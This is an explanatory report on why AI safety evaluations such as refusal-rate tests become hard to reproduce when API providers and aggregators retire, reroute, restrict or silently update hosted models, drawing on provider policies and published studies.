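# Reproducing AI model evaluations when models are withdrawn or cannot be reached through API aggregators

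## How hosted models are named, routed and withdrawn

In a model evaluation, researchers give an AI model a fixed set of inputs, then record and score its outputs. The score lets other people compare the model with other models or with its own earlier versions. In AI safety, the score might measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests. The result is more credible when others can repeat the evaluation.

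Repeating an evaluation is often hard because most researchers do not run the models they test. They send each input over the internet to a company that runs the model for them. This saves them from buying expensive hardware, but the company can replace the model, restrict it or switch it off, and it may then be impossible to check a published score.

In a simple refusal test, a researcher writes 100 prompts that ask for something harmful, sends each one to a language model and counts how often the model declines. One person can read 100 replies by hand, but testing twenty models produces 2,000, so researchers often use a second language model, called a judge, to label each reply as a refusal or as compliance. Suppose the judge labels 80 of the 100 replies as refusals, and the researcher publishes a refusal rate of 80%. If another group wants to check that figure a year later, what they need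 depends on what happened to each prompt on its way to the model and back.

### One request, from the test software to the host and back

A trained model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, set during training by its developer (the organisation that trained it). Some developers keep the weights private. Others publish them, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run such an open-weight model. A computer must load the weights before the model can be used, and a company that loads them and answers requests is a host. The host of a private model is usually the developer or a cloud company working with it. An open-weight model can have many hosts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 hosts for DeepSeek-V3.1 among the 29 companies visible to their own routing service in late 2025.

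An aggregator offers many models through one API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another) and forwards each request to a host. A researcher testing twenty models therefore doesn't need to open an account with every host. OpenRouter is a well-known aggregator, and its documentation is detailed enough to follow a request step by step.

The test software sends a model name, the prompt and settings such as a limit on reply length. OpenRouter looks the name up in its catalogue. According to OpenRouter's *Models*, each entry holds the `id` that callers put in their requests, a permanent `canonical_slug`, and an `expiration_date`, which stays empty unless the model's endpoint is due for withdrawal. The `id` and the slug can differ, so a paper that reports only the `id` can leave out a date that appears in the slug. For example, Nous Research's catalogue, which has the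 same format, lists one of Google's image models with the id "google/gemini-3-pro-image" and the canonical slug "google/gemini-3-pro-image-20260528".

A snapshot is a dated identifier meant to denote one fixed version of a model. An alias is an undated name whose underlying version can change, sometimes by design. OpenRouter's *Latest Resolution* covers aliases such as "~anthropic/claude-opus-latest", which lead to the newest model in a family. When Anthropic releases a new Opus model, calls to the alias start reaching it without any edit to the calling software. If the new model cannot work without a reasoning phase, OpenRouter turns reasoning on even where the request had turned it off. OpenRouter recommends the alias for benchmarking "the latest" model from each developer, and a concrete name for anyone who needs a fixed version. A refusal test run under the alias in March and again in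 June may well test two different models. The reply includes the name of the model that produced it, so researchers can check this later if they save the whole reply and not only the text. Developers also have their own aliases. *Inconsistent Model Name*, a thread on Google's developer forum, concerns calls to "gemini-flash-latest" that appeared on the user's dashboard as "gemini-2.5-flash".

After matching the name to a model in its catalogue, the aggregator sends the prompt to an endpoint, which is one model as served by one host, with its own numerical precision, limits and software. According to OpenRouter's *List all endpoints for a model*, the record for each endpoint includes the host, the maximum prompt and reply lengths, the supported settings, the recent success rate and the quantization. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits per number, which saves memory and can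 reduce quality. A single host may have several endpoints for one model. For instance, DeepInfra serves Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B through an 8-bit endpoint and another labelled "turbo".

Li and colleagues turn this into a definition. What a customer uses, they argue, is a "service object"

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t),

where v is the model variant, p the host, π the protocol (the format of requests and replies), W the usable context length, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. Their interest is commercial, and a safety researcher can mostly ignore the price. For anybody repeating a test, though, the last letter is awkward. A second group can look for the same v and the same p, but it can never have the same t, so it has to assume that nothing relevant changed in between or find some way of testing that. The same paper separates the exact released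 weights (the checkpoint) from the named variant and the model family, and its authors point out that a family can be widely available while the particular variant somebody needs is scarce. "We tested DeepSeek" is a statement about a family, and it gives a second group very little to go on.

According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the aggregator by default picks a host for each prompt at random, weighting the choice by each host's price, speed, reliability and whether its calls to external tools are well formed. If the chosen host fails, another takes over. The 100 prompts of the refusal test may therefore go to several hosts, in which case the published rate is an average weighted by traffic. Suppose one endpoint refuses 85% of the prompts and another refuses 70%. If the first receives 70% of the traffic, the measured rate is 80.5%. If the shares swap, the rate falls six points to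 74.5%, even though neither endpoint has changed. How much real hosts differ is an empirical question for later.

By default, OpenRouter may send a request to a host that does not support all of its settings, and the host ignores the unsupported ones and answers anyway. Callers can prevent this by setting `require_parameters`. For a few settings, such as tool use and reply format, OpenRouter prefers hosts that support them even without `require_parameters`. A researcher who fixes the random seed to make replies repeatable may therefore get replies from a host that ignored the seed.

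The remedy is pinning, which means fixing the snapshot and the host for every request and forbidding substitution. On OpenRouter, this requires a concrete model name, the endpoint's full name and fallback turned off. The full name matters because "deepinfra" matches both the 8-bit and the turbo endpoints, while "deepinfra/turbo" matches only the turbo endpoint. The drawback is that a pinned request fails when its endpoint is down.

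The reply then comes back with a status code, a number that shows whether the request succeeded. The code for success is 200. According to OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging*, the aggregator sends this code as soon as the host accepts the request, before the model has produced anything, and reports any later failure inside the body of the reply. Software that checks only the code will record an error message or a blank as the model's answer. Blank replies also occur when a reasoning model uses up its length limit on hidden reasoning. A judge still has to label a blank reply, and if it chooses "refusal", the model looks safer than it is.

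OpenRouter returns an error when a filter around the model blocks a prompt, but reports success when the model itself declines in a finished reply. Refusal tests usually measure the model's own behavior, so the evaluation software has to distinguish the two. If the caller has allowed fallback to other models, a refusal by the first can also trigger a request to the next before any text comes back. The researcher may then receive another model's answers to the prompts that the first model refused. Researchers can avoid this by naming a single model in the request.

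### What "reproducing" the test can mean

The second group, a year later, could mean any of three things by reproducing the 80%.

They could ask the first researcher for the 100 saved replies and score them again. This is re-analysis, and it requires the outputs, the scoring instructions and a human or automated scorer, but not the original model. It can show that the judge mistook blank replies for refusals, or that human readers would have counted 71, but not whether the model would produce such replies again or whether the replies came from the model named in the paper. The judge is often a hosted model too. If its host has withdrawn it, the group can rescore the replies with a new judge but cannot regenerate the old labels.

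A re-run sends the original prompts to the same model again under the original settings. It requires the exact prompts (including any hidden instructions that preceded them), the settings, and a working endpoint for the same weights, preferably at the same host. Even then the result will probably change a little, because the choice of each word usually involves chance. If the model refuses prompt i with probability pᵢ, and the replies are independent, the variance of the number of refusals is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With an average probability of 0.8 over 100 prompts, this is at most 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16, so the standard deviation is at most 4 refusals. For the difference between two runs it is at most √32, or about 5.7. If the original run gave 80 refusals, a drop to 75 is therefore within the expected variation, but a drop to 60 needs an explanation.

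The group could instead run the same prompts on a different model, which is a replication. This is nearly always possible because it needs only the prompts, the scoring method and a working model. It answers the broader question of whether the finding holds beyond the original model. If the new model refuses 55 prompts, the group learns something about that model but still doesn't know whether the original figure of 80 was right.

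Of the three, only the re-run depends on continued service of one particular model. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) warned in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that companies frequently replace older hosted models, possibly with little notice, and that nobody can then evaluate the withdrawn model or compare versions. They added that hosted models do not behave deterministically and offer few settings, which limits even a re-run done promptly. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who maintain a widely used evaluation library, wrote in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that outsiders could not re-run many headline results because the developers had never made the models publicly usable. For example, the team behind the first Llama paper had to copy the scores of two rival models, PaLM and Chinchilla, from those models' own reports because it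 could not run its own test code on them.

### How a model drops out

Some models become unavailable because their developers retire or withhold them. Requests sent through an aggregator can also fail for several other reasons, and what a second group can do to reproduce an evaluation depends heavily on the reason.

| What happens | What the test software receives | Does the model still exist somewhere? | Is a re-run still possible? |
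|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retires the model | An error on every call to the developer | Perhaps in the developer's storage; in public if the model is open-weight | Not for a private model, unless another host keeps serving it or the developer grants access |
| A host drops an open-weight model | An error from that host; through an aggregator with fallback on, possibly a normal reply from another host | Yes, in every downloaded copy | Yes, at another host or on one's own hardware, but not on the original endpoint |
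| The aggregator never offered the model | An error, because the catalogue has no such name | Usually, at the developer's own API or as a download | Yes, if the group can get access by that other route |
| The aggregator lists the model without an endpoint | A catalogue entry that looks normal, then an error on every call | Unclear from the listing alone | Not through this aggregator for now; perhaps elsewhere or later |
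| The host closes the model to new or unapproved users | Normal replies for some accounts, a permission error for others | Yes, and it is running | Only for those who have access |
| Calls reach the host but fail | Timeouts, rate limits, server errors or blank replies | Yes | Usually, after a wait or a change of settings |
| The name stays and the model behind it changes | Normal replies | The old version may survive under a dated name | Only if some host still serves that version |

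The first two rows are easy to confuse, because both end in a notice and a date. OpenAI moves its models from "active" to "deprecated" to "shutdown", and after the last step the standard API no longer accepts requests for them. If the weights are private, outsiders usually can't run the model after that. When a host drops an open-weight model, the model can still be run elsewhere. Novita AI's *LLM Serverless Model Deprecation Notice* (2026) announced the removal of eight such models from the company's shared service that day, 22 May, and of six more two weeks later. Five of those six stayed available to customers who rent their own dedicated machines, and the company named reproducibility as one reason to do so. It also recommended substitutes for most of the models, but those for Qwen2.5-7B have 27 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. A group that switches to a substitute can keep using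 its script, but it is then doing a replication instead of a re-run, perhaps without noticing.

OpenRouter's format allows a model to be listed without an endpoint. A sample answer in its documentation shows GPT-4 with an empty list of endpoints, though this only illustrates the format and is not evidence about GPT-4 itself. Manifest's *OpenRouter 404*, a software vendor's help page, attributes the error "No endpoints found for the requested model" to a wrong name, a deprecated model or a moment when every host is down. The caller's own restrictions can also cause an error. OpenRouter returns a 404 when the hosts allowed by the account and those allowed by the request do not overlap, yet its *Errors and Debugging* page lists a 503 for a request whose routing requirements no available host meets. A researcher cannot tell from the code alone whether the model is gone for good, so it helps to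 save the catalogue entry and the endpoint list on the day of the failure.

Providers may close a model to new users before retiring it. Under Databricks' *Retired models policy*, only customers who used a model in the 30 days before the announcement keep access to it until retirement. Google Cloud's *Open models* reserves the right to restrict new use of a deprecated model. Access can also depend on approval. At the University of California San Diego, Triton AI's *Errors and retries* lists a 403 for a key that lacks permission for the requested resource and a 404 for a model that does not exist. In these cases, the original authors may still be able to re-run their own test when an independent group cannot, even though the independent group's check would be worth more.

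Technical failures can also change a study's panel, the set of models it tests, even though the affected models still exist. For example, one team might retry a failing endpoint for a week and include the model, while another might drop it after an afternoon.

In the last row, the calls succeed without error and the judge labels the replies, but the refusal rate is 68 instead of the earlier 80. If an alias has moved to a new version, the model name saved with each reply will show the change. If a host has changed an endpoint's precision or software but kept its name, the saved name will still match, and the group would have to compare the new replies statistically with the old ones, which is possible only if somebody kept them.

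## What providers' records show about retirement and access

Developers and hosts announce most retirements in advance, on public pages that list each model with its shutdown date and a suggested replacement. A group that wants to repeat the refusal test can learn from these pages how much time it has, whether it may still call the model, and what will happen to requests after the shutdown date. The companies revise the pages often, and several dates that were upcoming in October 2026 had passed by early December.

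### Notice periods and access during notice

OpenAI's *Deprecations* requires at least six months' notice before a generally available model is shut down and at least three months for a specialized variant, but a preview model may get only two weeks. OpenAI may shut models down sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Google lists the earliest possible shutdown dates in *Gemini deprecations* and promises advance notice of the exact date, but sets no minimum. Among the hosts, Databricks gives 30 or 90 days' notice under its *AI models maintenance policy*. Groq, which mainly serves open-weight models, sets no minimum in its *Model Deprecation*. It gave users of several Llama 3.2 preview models seven days' notice in April 2025, and users of two Llama 3 models 91 days that summer.

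| Company | Stated minimum notice | Who can call the model during notice | What a call returns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialized variants; about 2 weeks for previews | Existing users, until the shutdown date | An error, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No restriction stated | A 404 error |
| Google (Gemini API) | Advance notice of unstated length | No general rule; only past users for Gemini 2.5 | An error, or a reply from a newer model |
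| Databricks | 30 or 90 days | Only customers who used the model in the 30 days before | An error, for some models after a period of replies from a similar version |
| Groq | None | All current users | An error, for some models after a period of replies from the replacement |

Anthropic's notice periods have shrunk to the minimum. It gave 181 days for Claude 2 in January 2025 and 189 days for Claude Opus 3 that June, but each of its five announcements in 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days. OpenAI has sometimes given less notice than its own minimum. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4.1 and two snapshots of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027. This three months' notice was half of what its policy promises for generally available models, and OpenAI mentioned no safety or compliance concern on the page. It gave the full six months for GPT-5 and o3.

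Sixty days' notice is enough for a paper's original authors to rerun their script, if they see the announcement. It is much less useful to other researchers who read the paper during those two months and still have to obtain the prompts, an account and a budget.

The word "deprecated" also means different things to different companies. At Anthropic, a deprecated model still works, but the company no longer recommends it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page defined a deprecated model as closed to new customers. Databricks closes a model to new customers even earlier, when it marks the model as "legacy", which can happen before the model has a retirement date. When Groq withdrew Llama 3.3 70B from its free and developer tiers in August 2026, enterprise customers with a committed-spend contract could still use it. The endpoint may therefore still exist after its published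 shutdown date, but only for customers with a contract that few academic groups are likely to have.

Companies give mostly operational reasons for retiring models. Anthropic says it retires them to free capacity for new releases, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies. OpenAI has cited reliability, declining usage and a simpler choice of models for developers. Databricks considers how popular a model is, how much production work depends on it and whether a suitable replacement exists. By these criteria, a model that only researchers still use is an obvious candidate for retirement, because it takes up hardware and earns little. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights long term and hopes to make past models available again at some point, but outside groups cannot use the preserved weights until someone serves them.

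### How long models stay in service

A model's service life is the time from its release to the day calls to it stop working or start going to another model. Google publishes release dates. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the date in the snapshot's name is a good substitute, although it can be days or weeks before the public release.

| Model | Counted from | End of service | Days | Months (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
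| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,228 | 40 |
| GPT-4o (first snapshot) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 893 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 774 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 676 | 22 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 604 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 (rerouted) | 532 | 17 |
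| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (first snapshot) | 20 June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 495 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 491 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 481 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 111 | 4 |
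| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (scheduled) | 63 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 (rerouted) | 56 | 2 |

Most of these models lasted between one and two years. A study that tests a model in its first month and is published a year later may therefore come out just as the model is withdrawn, or afterwards. Claude Opus 4.1 was available through Anthropic's own API for exactly a year from the date in its name.

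Newer models seem to have shorter lives, partly because a model released in 2026 can appear in a table of retired models only if its life was short. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, is still active, and Anthropic will not retire it before February 2027, so its lifespan is not yet known. The very short lives of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon in 2026 are still remarkable, because Google had released both as generally available models rather than previews.

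Published dates can also be wrong or out of date. GitLab's *Remove Claude Sonnet 3.5 due to Anthropic deprecation and retirement*, a planning note for the company's coding assistant, lists the model's retirement date as 22 October 2025, but Anthropic's page now lists 28 October. In August 2026, OpenAI's page listed one GPT-4 preview snapshot twice, once as shut down in March and once as due to shut down in October. Recommended replacements change too. OpenAI's page recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5 in August, but the November version recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. Two groups that both switched to the recommended replacement could therefore have tested different models.

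### Old names that lead to new models

Google defines a shut-down model as one that is completely turned off and whose endpoint is gone. In several recent cases, however, the model's name kept working but led to a different model. According to Google's release notes, the company deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026 and from that day sent all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The notes contain no earlier warning, though Google may have told customers another way. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks earlier, advertising an introductory price that would last until the end of the year.

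Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement was longer and more confusing. In June 2026, Google listed 16 October as the model's earliest shutdown date. On 18 September, it limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, to preserve capacity, but said the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Google deprecated the model on 2 November, 45 days later, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a site that republishes such announcements. The site also has a 1 December entry in which Google confirms that requests for "gemini-2.5-pro" now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line rather than its Pro line.

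A script for the refusal test would still run under that model name today, but on a model that the original paper never tested. At Anthropic, the same script would stop with an error. Google handles retired models differently on its cloud platform, where a request for one typically returns a 404, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. An error is much better for evaluators because they at least know that they have no result.

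Preview models get the least protection. Google announced on 26 February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would shut down on 9 March, and on 9 March it redirected the model's name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer cited Google's rule that preview models get at least two weeks between deprecation and shutdown; the actual interval was 11 days.

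Some hosts temporarily redirect requests for a retired model to its replacement. Groq sent requests for Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B from 20 December 2024 until 24 January 2025, when it began returning errors. It warned users that the replies might differ. Databricks redirects requests when a model's developer gives less notice of retirement than Databricks has promised its customers, provided that the replacement costs the same and is backwards compatible. It sent calls for Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro between 26 March and 7 June 2026. A backwards-compatible replacement keeps customers' software running but may not refuse the same prompts as the original model.

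### Different end dates at different hosts

A developer's retirement date applies only to the developer's own platforms. Anthropic says that Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, and Google's cloud platform set their own schedules for Claude models. This can give a second group extra time to reproduce an evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic had retired it. Bedrock's retirement date for Cohere's Command R was 338 days after Cohere's own.

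A host can also stop offering a model months before its developer retires it. T-Systems, a German IT company that resells access to models, lists 30 November 2026 as the end date for Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 in *Scheduled for Retirement*. Anthropic doesn't plan to retire any of them before June 2027. A researcher whose university bought access through T-Systems would lose the models while they were still available elsewhere, but could probably finish a re-run by opening an account with Anthropic.

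Hosts also withdraw models that serve as judges. Some evaluations score replies with Llama Guard, a family of open-weight classifiers from Meta that label text as safe or unsafe. Groq replaced Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4 in June 2025, on 28 days' notice, and nine months later replaced Llama Guard 4 with a safety model from OpenAI, on 23 days' notice. A group that used Llama Guard 3 through Groq in May 2025 would have had to change judges twice by the following spring or run Llama Guard 3 on its own machine.

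### Settings and tools that companies withdraw

Companies retire settings as well as models. The most important setting for evaluation is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Researchers often set it to zero to make replies more repeatable. Google deprecated temperature and two related settings in July 2026. Anthropic removed the same three from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error for any request that includes them. Under earlier versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value other than the default. Researchers can avoid these errors by deleting the setting from the script, but the test then no longer runs under the conditions described in the original paper.

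OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored "prompt objects" and its Evals platform, where customers could build and run tests of models. According to OpenAI, existing tests were read-only by mid-November. Anyone who kept the only copy of a study's prompts or scoring rules on the platform had to copy them elsewhere before the shutdown. A shutdown like this can remove a study's materials while the model it tested is still available.

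### Suspended and restricted releases

Retirement pages don't reliably show interruptions in service. Claude Fable 5 was out of service for about 18 days in 2026, but Anthropic's page lists it as active, with retirement no sooner than June 2027. A reader who relied on the page alone would assume the model had been continuously available and could not tell why a study from those weeks had left it out.

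Some of the most capable models are also closed to most researchers at first. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra only to selected users, and Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon. Researchers without access cannot check a developer's published safety scores during that period, when interest in the scores is greatest.

Independent groups had only nine weeks to test Argon. Google made it generally available through the Gemini API on 13 October 2026. On 1 December, according to Releasebot, Google deprecated it and announced that all requests for it would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Google says that existing software will keep working, but warns that Carbon can spend more tokens on reasoning before it replies. That could lead to more blank replies in a test with a fixed limit on reply length.

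Access restrictions can also apply to a retired model's replacement. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview in February 2027, and the page lists "The most capable cyber model available to you" where it would normally name a specific replacement. That model depends on the customer's permissions, so two groups that follow the same advice may test different models, and neither can tell from the page which one the other used.

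### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Retirement pages cover the end of a model's life. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) asked what companies disclose while a model is in service, and in particular whether an outsider can tell that the model behind an API is the one described in the developer's safety report. They call an undisclosed change that affects users a "silent update". The change may be to the weights, a hidden instruction, a safety filter or the routing of requests.

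The scorecard covers nine developers that run their own APIs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). It has 29 questions on subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement policy and safety reports, plus four that apply only to hosts. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, an access date and a passage of text for each score. Where a page had changed or was unclear, the scorer consulted archived copies from up to a year earlier. A co-author then checked whether the cited passages supported the scores and whether similar evidence had earned similar scores, but did not rescore the companies from scratch.

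The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. These totals are hard to interpret because they combine quite different things, such as a long notice period and a machine-readable changelog. There was also no second scorer, so we don't know how much another person's scores would differ. Meta's API was open only to approved users for part of the study. The counts for individual questions are more useful than the totals.

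| Property | Developers that have it |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Published numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented name that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A published map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 (in part) |
| A way for outsiders to link an API response to a published safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

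Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but mostly to record launches and prices. Only three or four developers describe changes in the behavior of existing models (the paper gives both figures), and two flag changes relevant to safety.

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives detailed scores for systems called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". According to Abraham and Bucknall, the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced its scores, so an outsider who finds a different refusal rate cannot tell whether the model has changed or the report tested a different version. OpenAI has scheduled the API snapshot's shutdown for 11 December 2026, after which outsiders won't be able to make the comparison through the standard API.

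Anthropic comes closest to an exact link between an API response and an evaluation. Its safety report for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, and the API has a fixed name for that snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Anthropic still gets a zero for the link between response and evaluation because the only evidence that the API is serving the snapshot is the name Anthropic attaches to each reply. A reader who trusts the name can match a reply from Opus 4.7 to its report, so under this strict standard the zero in the last row reflects a lack of proof more than a lack of labels. Researchers trying to explain a changed score need that proof, because an unannounced update would leave the name unchanged.

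DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" is the clearest case of a name that stayed the same while the model changed. The name has worked continuously since May 2024, and over nineteen months it went through ten documented releases, about one every two months. A paper that reports only "deepseek-chat, 2025" could refer to any of several models. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its release notes, so a reader who knows the exact day of the test can usually work out the version, but the notes are of little help if the paper gives no date.

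Companies' terms of service can also hinder independent checks. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms do so explicitly, banning access for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) prohibit using the service to compete with them, which a company could interpret broadly enough to cover evaluation, so six is best read as an upper estimate. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports named benchmarking among the concerns. But OpenAI is a direct rival, so its case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university group. The uncertainty can still discourage researchers. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing in the public interest.

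### What documents leave open about the served model

Almost all of this evidence consists of what companies have chosen to publish about themselves. A retirement page can establish the last day a model name was supposed to work, but it cannot show that the name referred to the same model until then. Outsiders usually cannot see hidden instructions, filters or routing. However, a missing changelog entry is not evidence that anything changed. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score reflects a lack of disclosure and does not imply misconduct.

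The details that some hosts publish show that the same model name can refer to different services. Azure OpenAI applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a test of GPT-5 could find different refusal rates on the two platforms even if the weights were identical. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it serves each model, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The other six hosts in the Scorecard do not, so a researcher who gets different results for that model on Together AI and Groq cannot tell from the documents whether precision is a cause.

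Replicate offers the strongest check in the sample on whether a deployed model has changed. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code that is computed from the deployed files and changes if they change. A researcher who records the hash can later confirm that the same version is running, and earlier versions stay available under their own hashes. None of the nine developers offers an equivalent for its own models.

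## How many published studies rest on retired models

Anyone can count the studies whose models readers can no longer call by comparing retirement dates with publication dates. The most direct count comes from biomedicine, where *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that 41.6% of the model mentions it collected were of models that developers had retired before the paper mentioning them came out or would retire within two years afterwards. This figure depends heavily on the counting method.

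### From abstracts to retirement dates

Wolfrath and colleagues searched PubMed, a large public index of biomedical research, for papers from 2022 onwards with terms such as "large language model" or "artificial intelligence" in the title or abstract, excluding reviews, editorials and letters. They then used a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o at temperature zero to read each abstract. They instructed it to return the most specific model name in the abstract if the study applied an existing model to a biomedical task. They excluded papers that mainly presented a new model.

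Two people checked 50 of the results and put the average accuracy at 96.2%. Five-sixths of the errors were names that GPT-4o had missed, and the rest were names it had made up. This check is weak because only 13.9% of the abstracts contained a qualifying name, so a random sample of 50 would include about seven such abstracts. Wolfrath and colleagues also do not say how they chose their 50.

They then merged spelling variants and removed older text-analysis models, protein models and bare family names such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT". This cut 16,216 raw names to 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. A mention is one model in one paper, so a study that compares four models counts four times. They looked up release and retirement dates for the 50 most-mentioned models, mostly on the developers' pages. The percentages are shares of mentions, and the share of papers could be higher or lower.

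Commercial closed models made up 77.7% of the mentions (6,936) and open-weight models 12.2% (1,089). The remaining 10.1% (906) were products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no public version or retirement schedule. OpenAI's models accounted for 65.7%. The retirement date fell within the two-year limit in 3,715 cases (41.6%), and the model had already been retired when the paper appeared in 256 cases (2.9%). Across all models with a past or announced retirement date, the average gap between publication and retirement was 546 days, or about 18 months.

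| Model | Papers | Retirement date in the study | Published in the two years before retirement | Published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 23 October 2026 | 62% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1,302 | None | Not counted | Not counted |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | 23 October 2026 | 54% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 172 | 28 October 2025 | 67% | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 24 September 2025 | 57% | 43 |
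| Grok 3 | 69 | 15 May 2026 | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-3 | 63 | 4 January 2024 | 48% | 32 |

### Why 2.9% and 28.5% describe the same papers

Wolfrath and colleagues also report that 28.5% of mentions of retired models were published after the model retired. This figure and the 2.9% figure count the same 256 mentions. The 2.9% is their share of all 8,931 mentions, while the 28.5% is their share of the 898 mentions of models that had retired by the time the team compiled its retirement dates.

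The lower figure was almost bound to be small because its denominator includes the other 8,033 mentions, which concern models that were still running, had no retirement date or were open-weight. None of these mentions could have come from a paper published after the model's retirement. GPT-4 alone accounts for nearly 2,500 of them.

The higher figure is more useful to researchers because it better reflects how often a paper appears too late for readers to call its model. It is probably still a little low. The yearly counts stop in March 2026, before Grok 3 retired in May and Gemini 2.0 Flash in June, so none of the 134 papers counted for those two models could have come out after retirement. Without those papers, the share is 256 of 764, or 33.5%. However, more than half of the 256 cases involve three models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3), and models that stay available longer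 may have fewer late papers.

A study published after a model's retirement may have tested the model while it was still available. For example, a team could have tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the summer of 2025 and spent the following winter in peer review. There is nothing wrong with that work, and the team may have had time to repeat it before the model was retired. Readers who first saw the study in the journal could not repeat it, though a preprint might have given them a few months to do so.

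### What the 41.6% leaves out

GPT-4o affects the share most. Wolfrath and colleagues write that it has an announced retirement date, but their table lists it as active with no date, and their totals appear to be based on the table. All 1,318 mentions of GPT-4o therefore count as safe, although three GPT-4o snapshots now have end dates between October 2026 and January 2027. If all those mentions fell within the two-year limit, the share would rise from 41.6% to 56%. The real increase would be smaller because some of the papers came out in 2024, too early to qualify.

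The 41.6% excludes papers published more than two years before their model's shutdown date, including more than a third of the GPT-4 papers, although their readers have lost access to the model too. A simpler measure would be the share of all mentions whose model is now gone, whatever the paper's age. The study's table gives a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1, which account for 3,920 mentions. If OpenAI kept to that date for all four, adding the 898 earlier cases gives about 4,800 mentions, or 54% of the total. This figure covers only access through the developers, because another host may still serve some of these models.

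It is also unclear whether the 3,715 includes the 256 papers that came out after retirement. The study's abstract combines the two groups, but the table lists them separately. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, the table shows 67% of papers appearing in the two years before retirement and the other 33% afterwards. If the 3,715 excludes the later papers, the combined share is 44.5%.

The percentage also depends on which models are counted. Including open-weight models and unversioned products lowers it, because they cannot have a retirement date in this method. Among commercial closed models alone, it is 54% (3,715 of 6,936 mentions). Treating open-weight models as permanent is reasonable only for groups that can run the weights themselves, since hosting services also drop these models.

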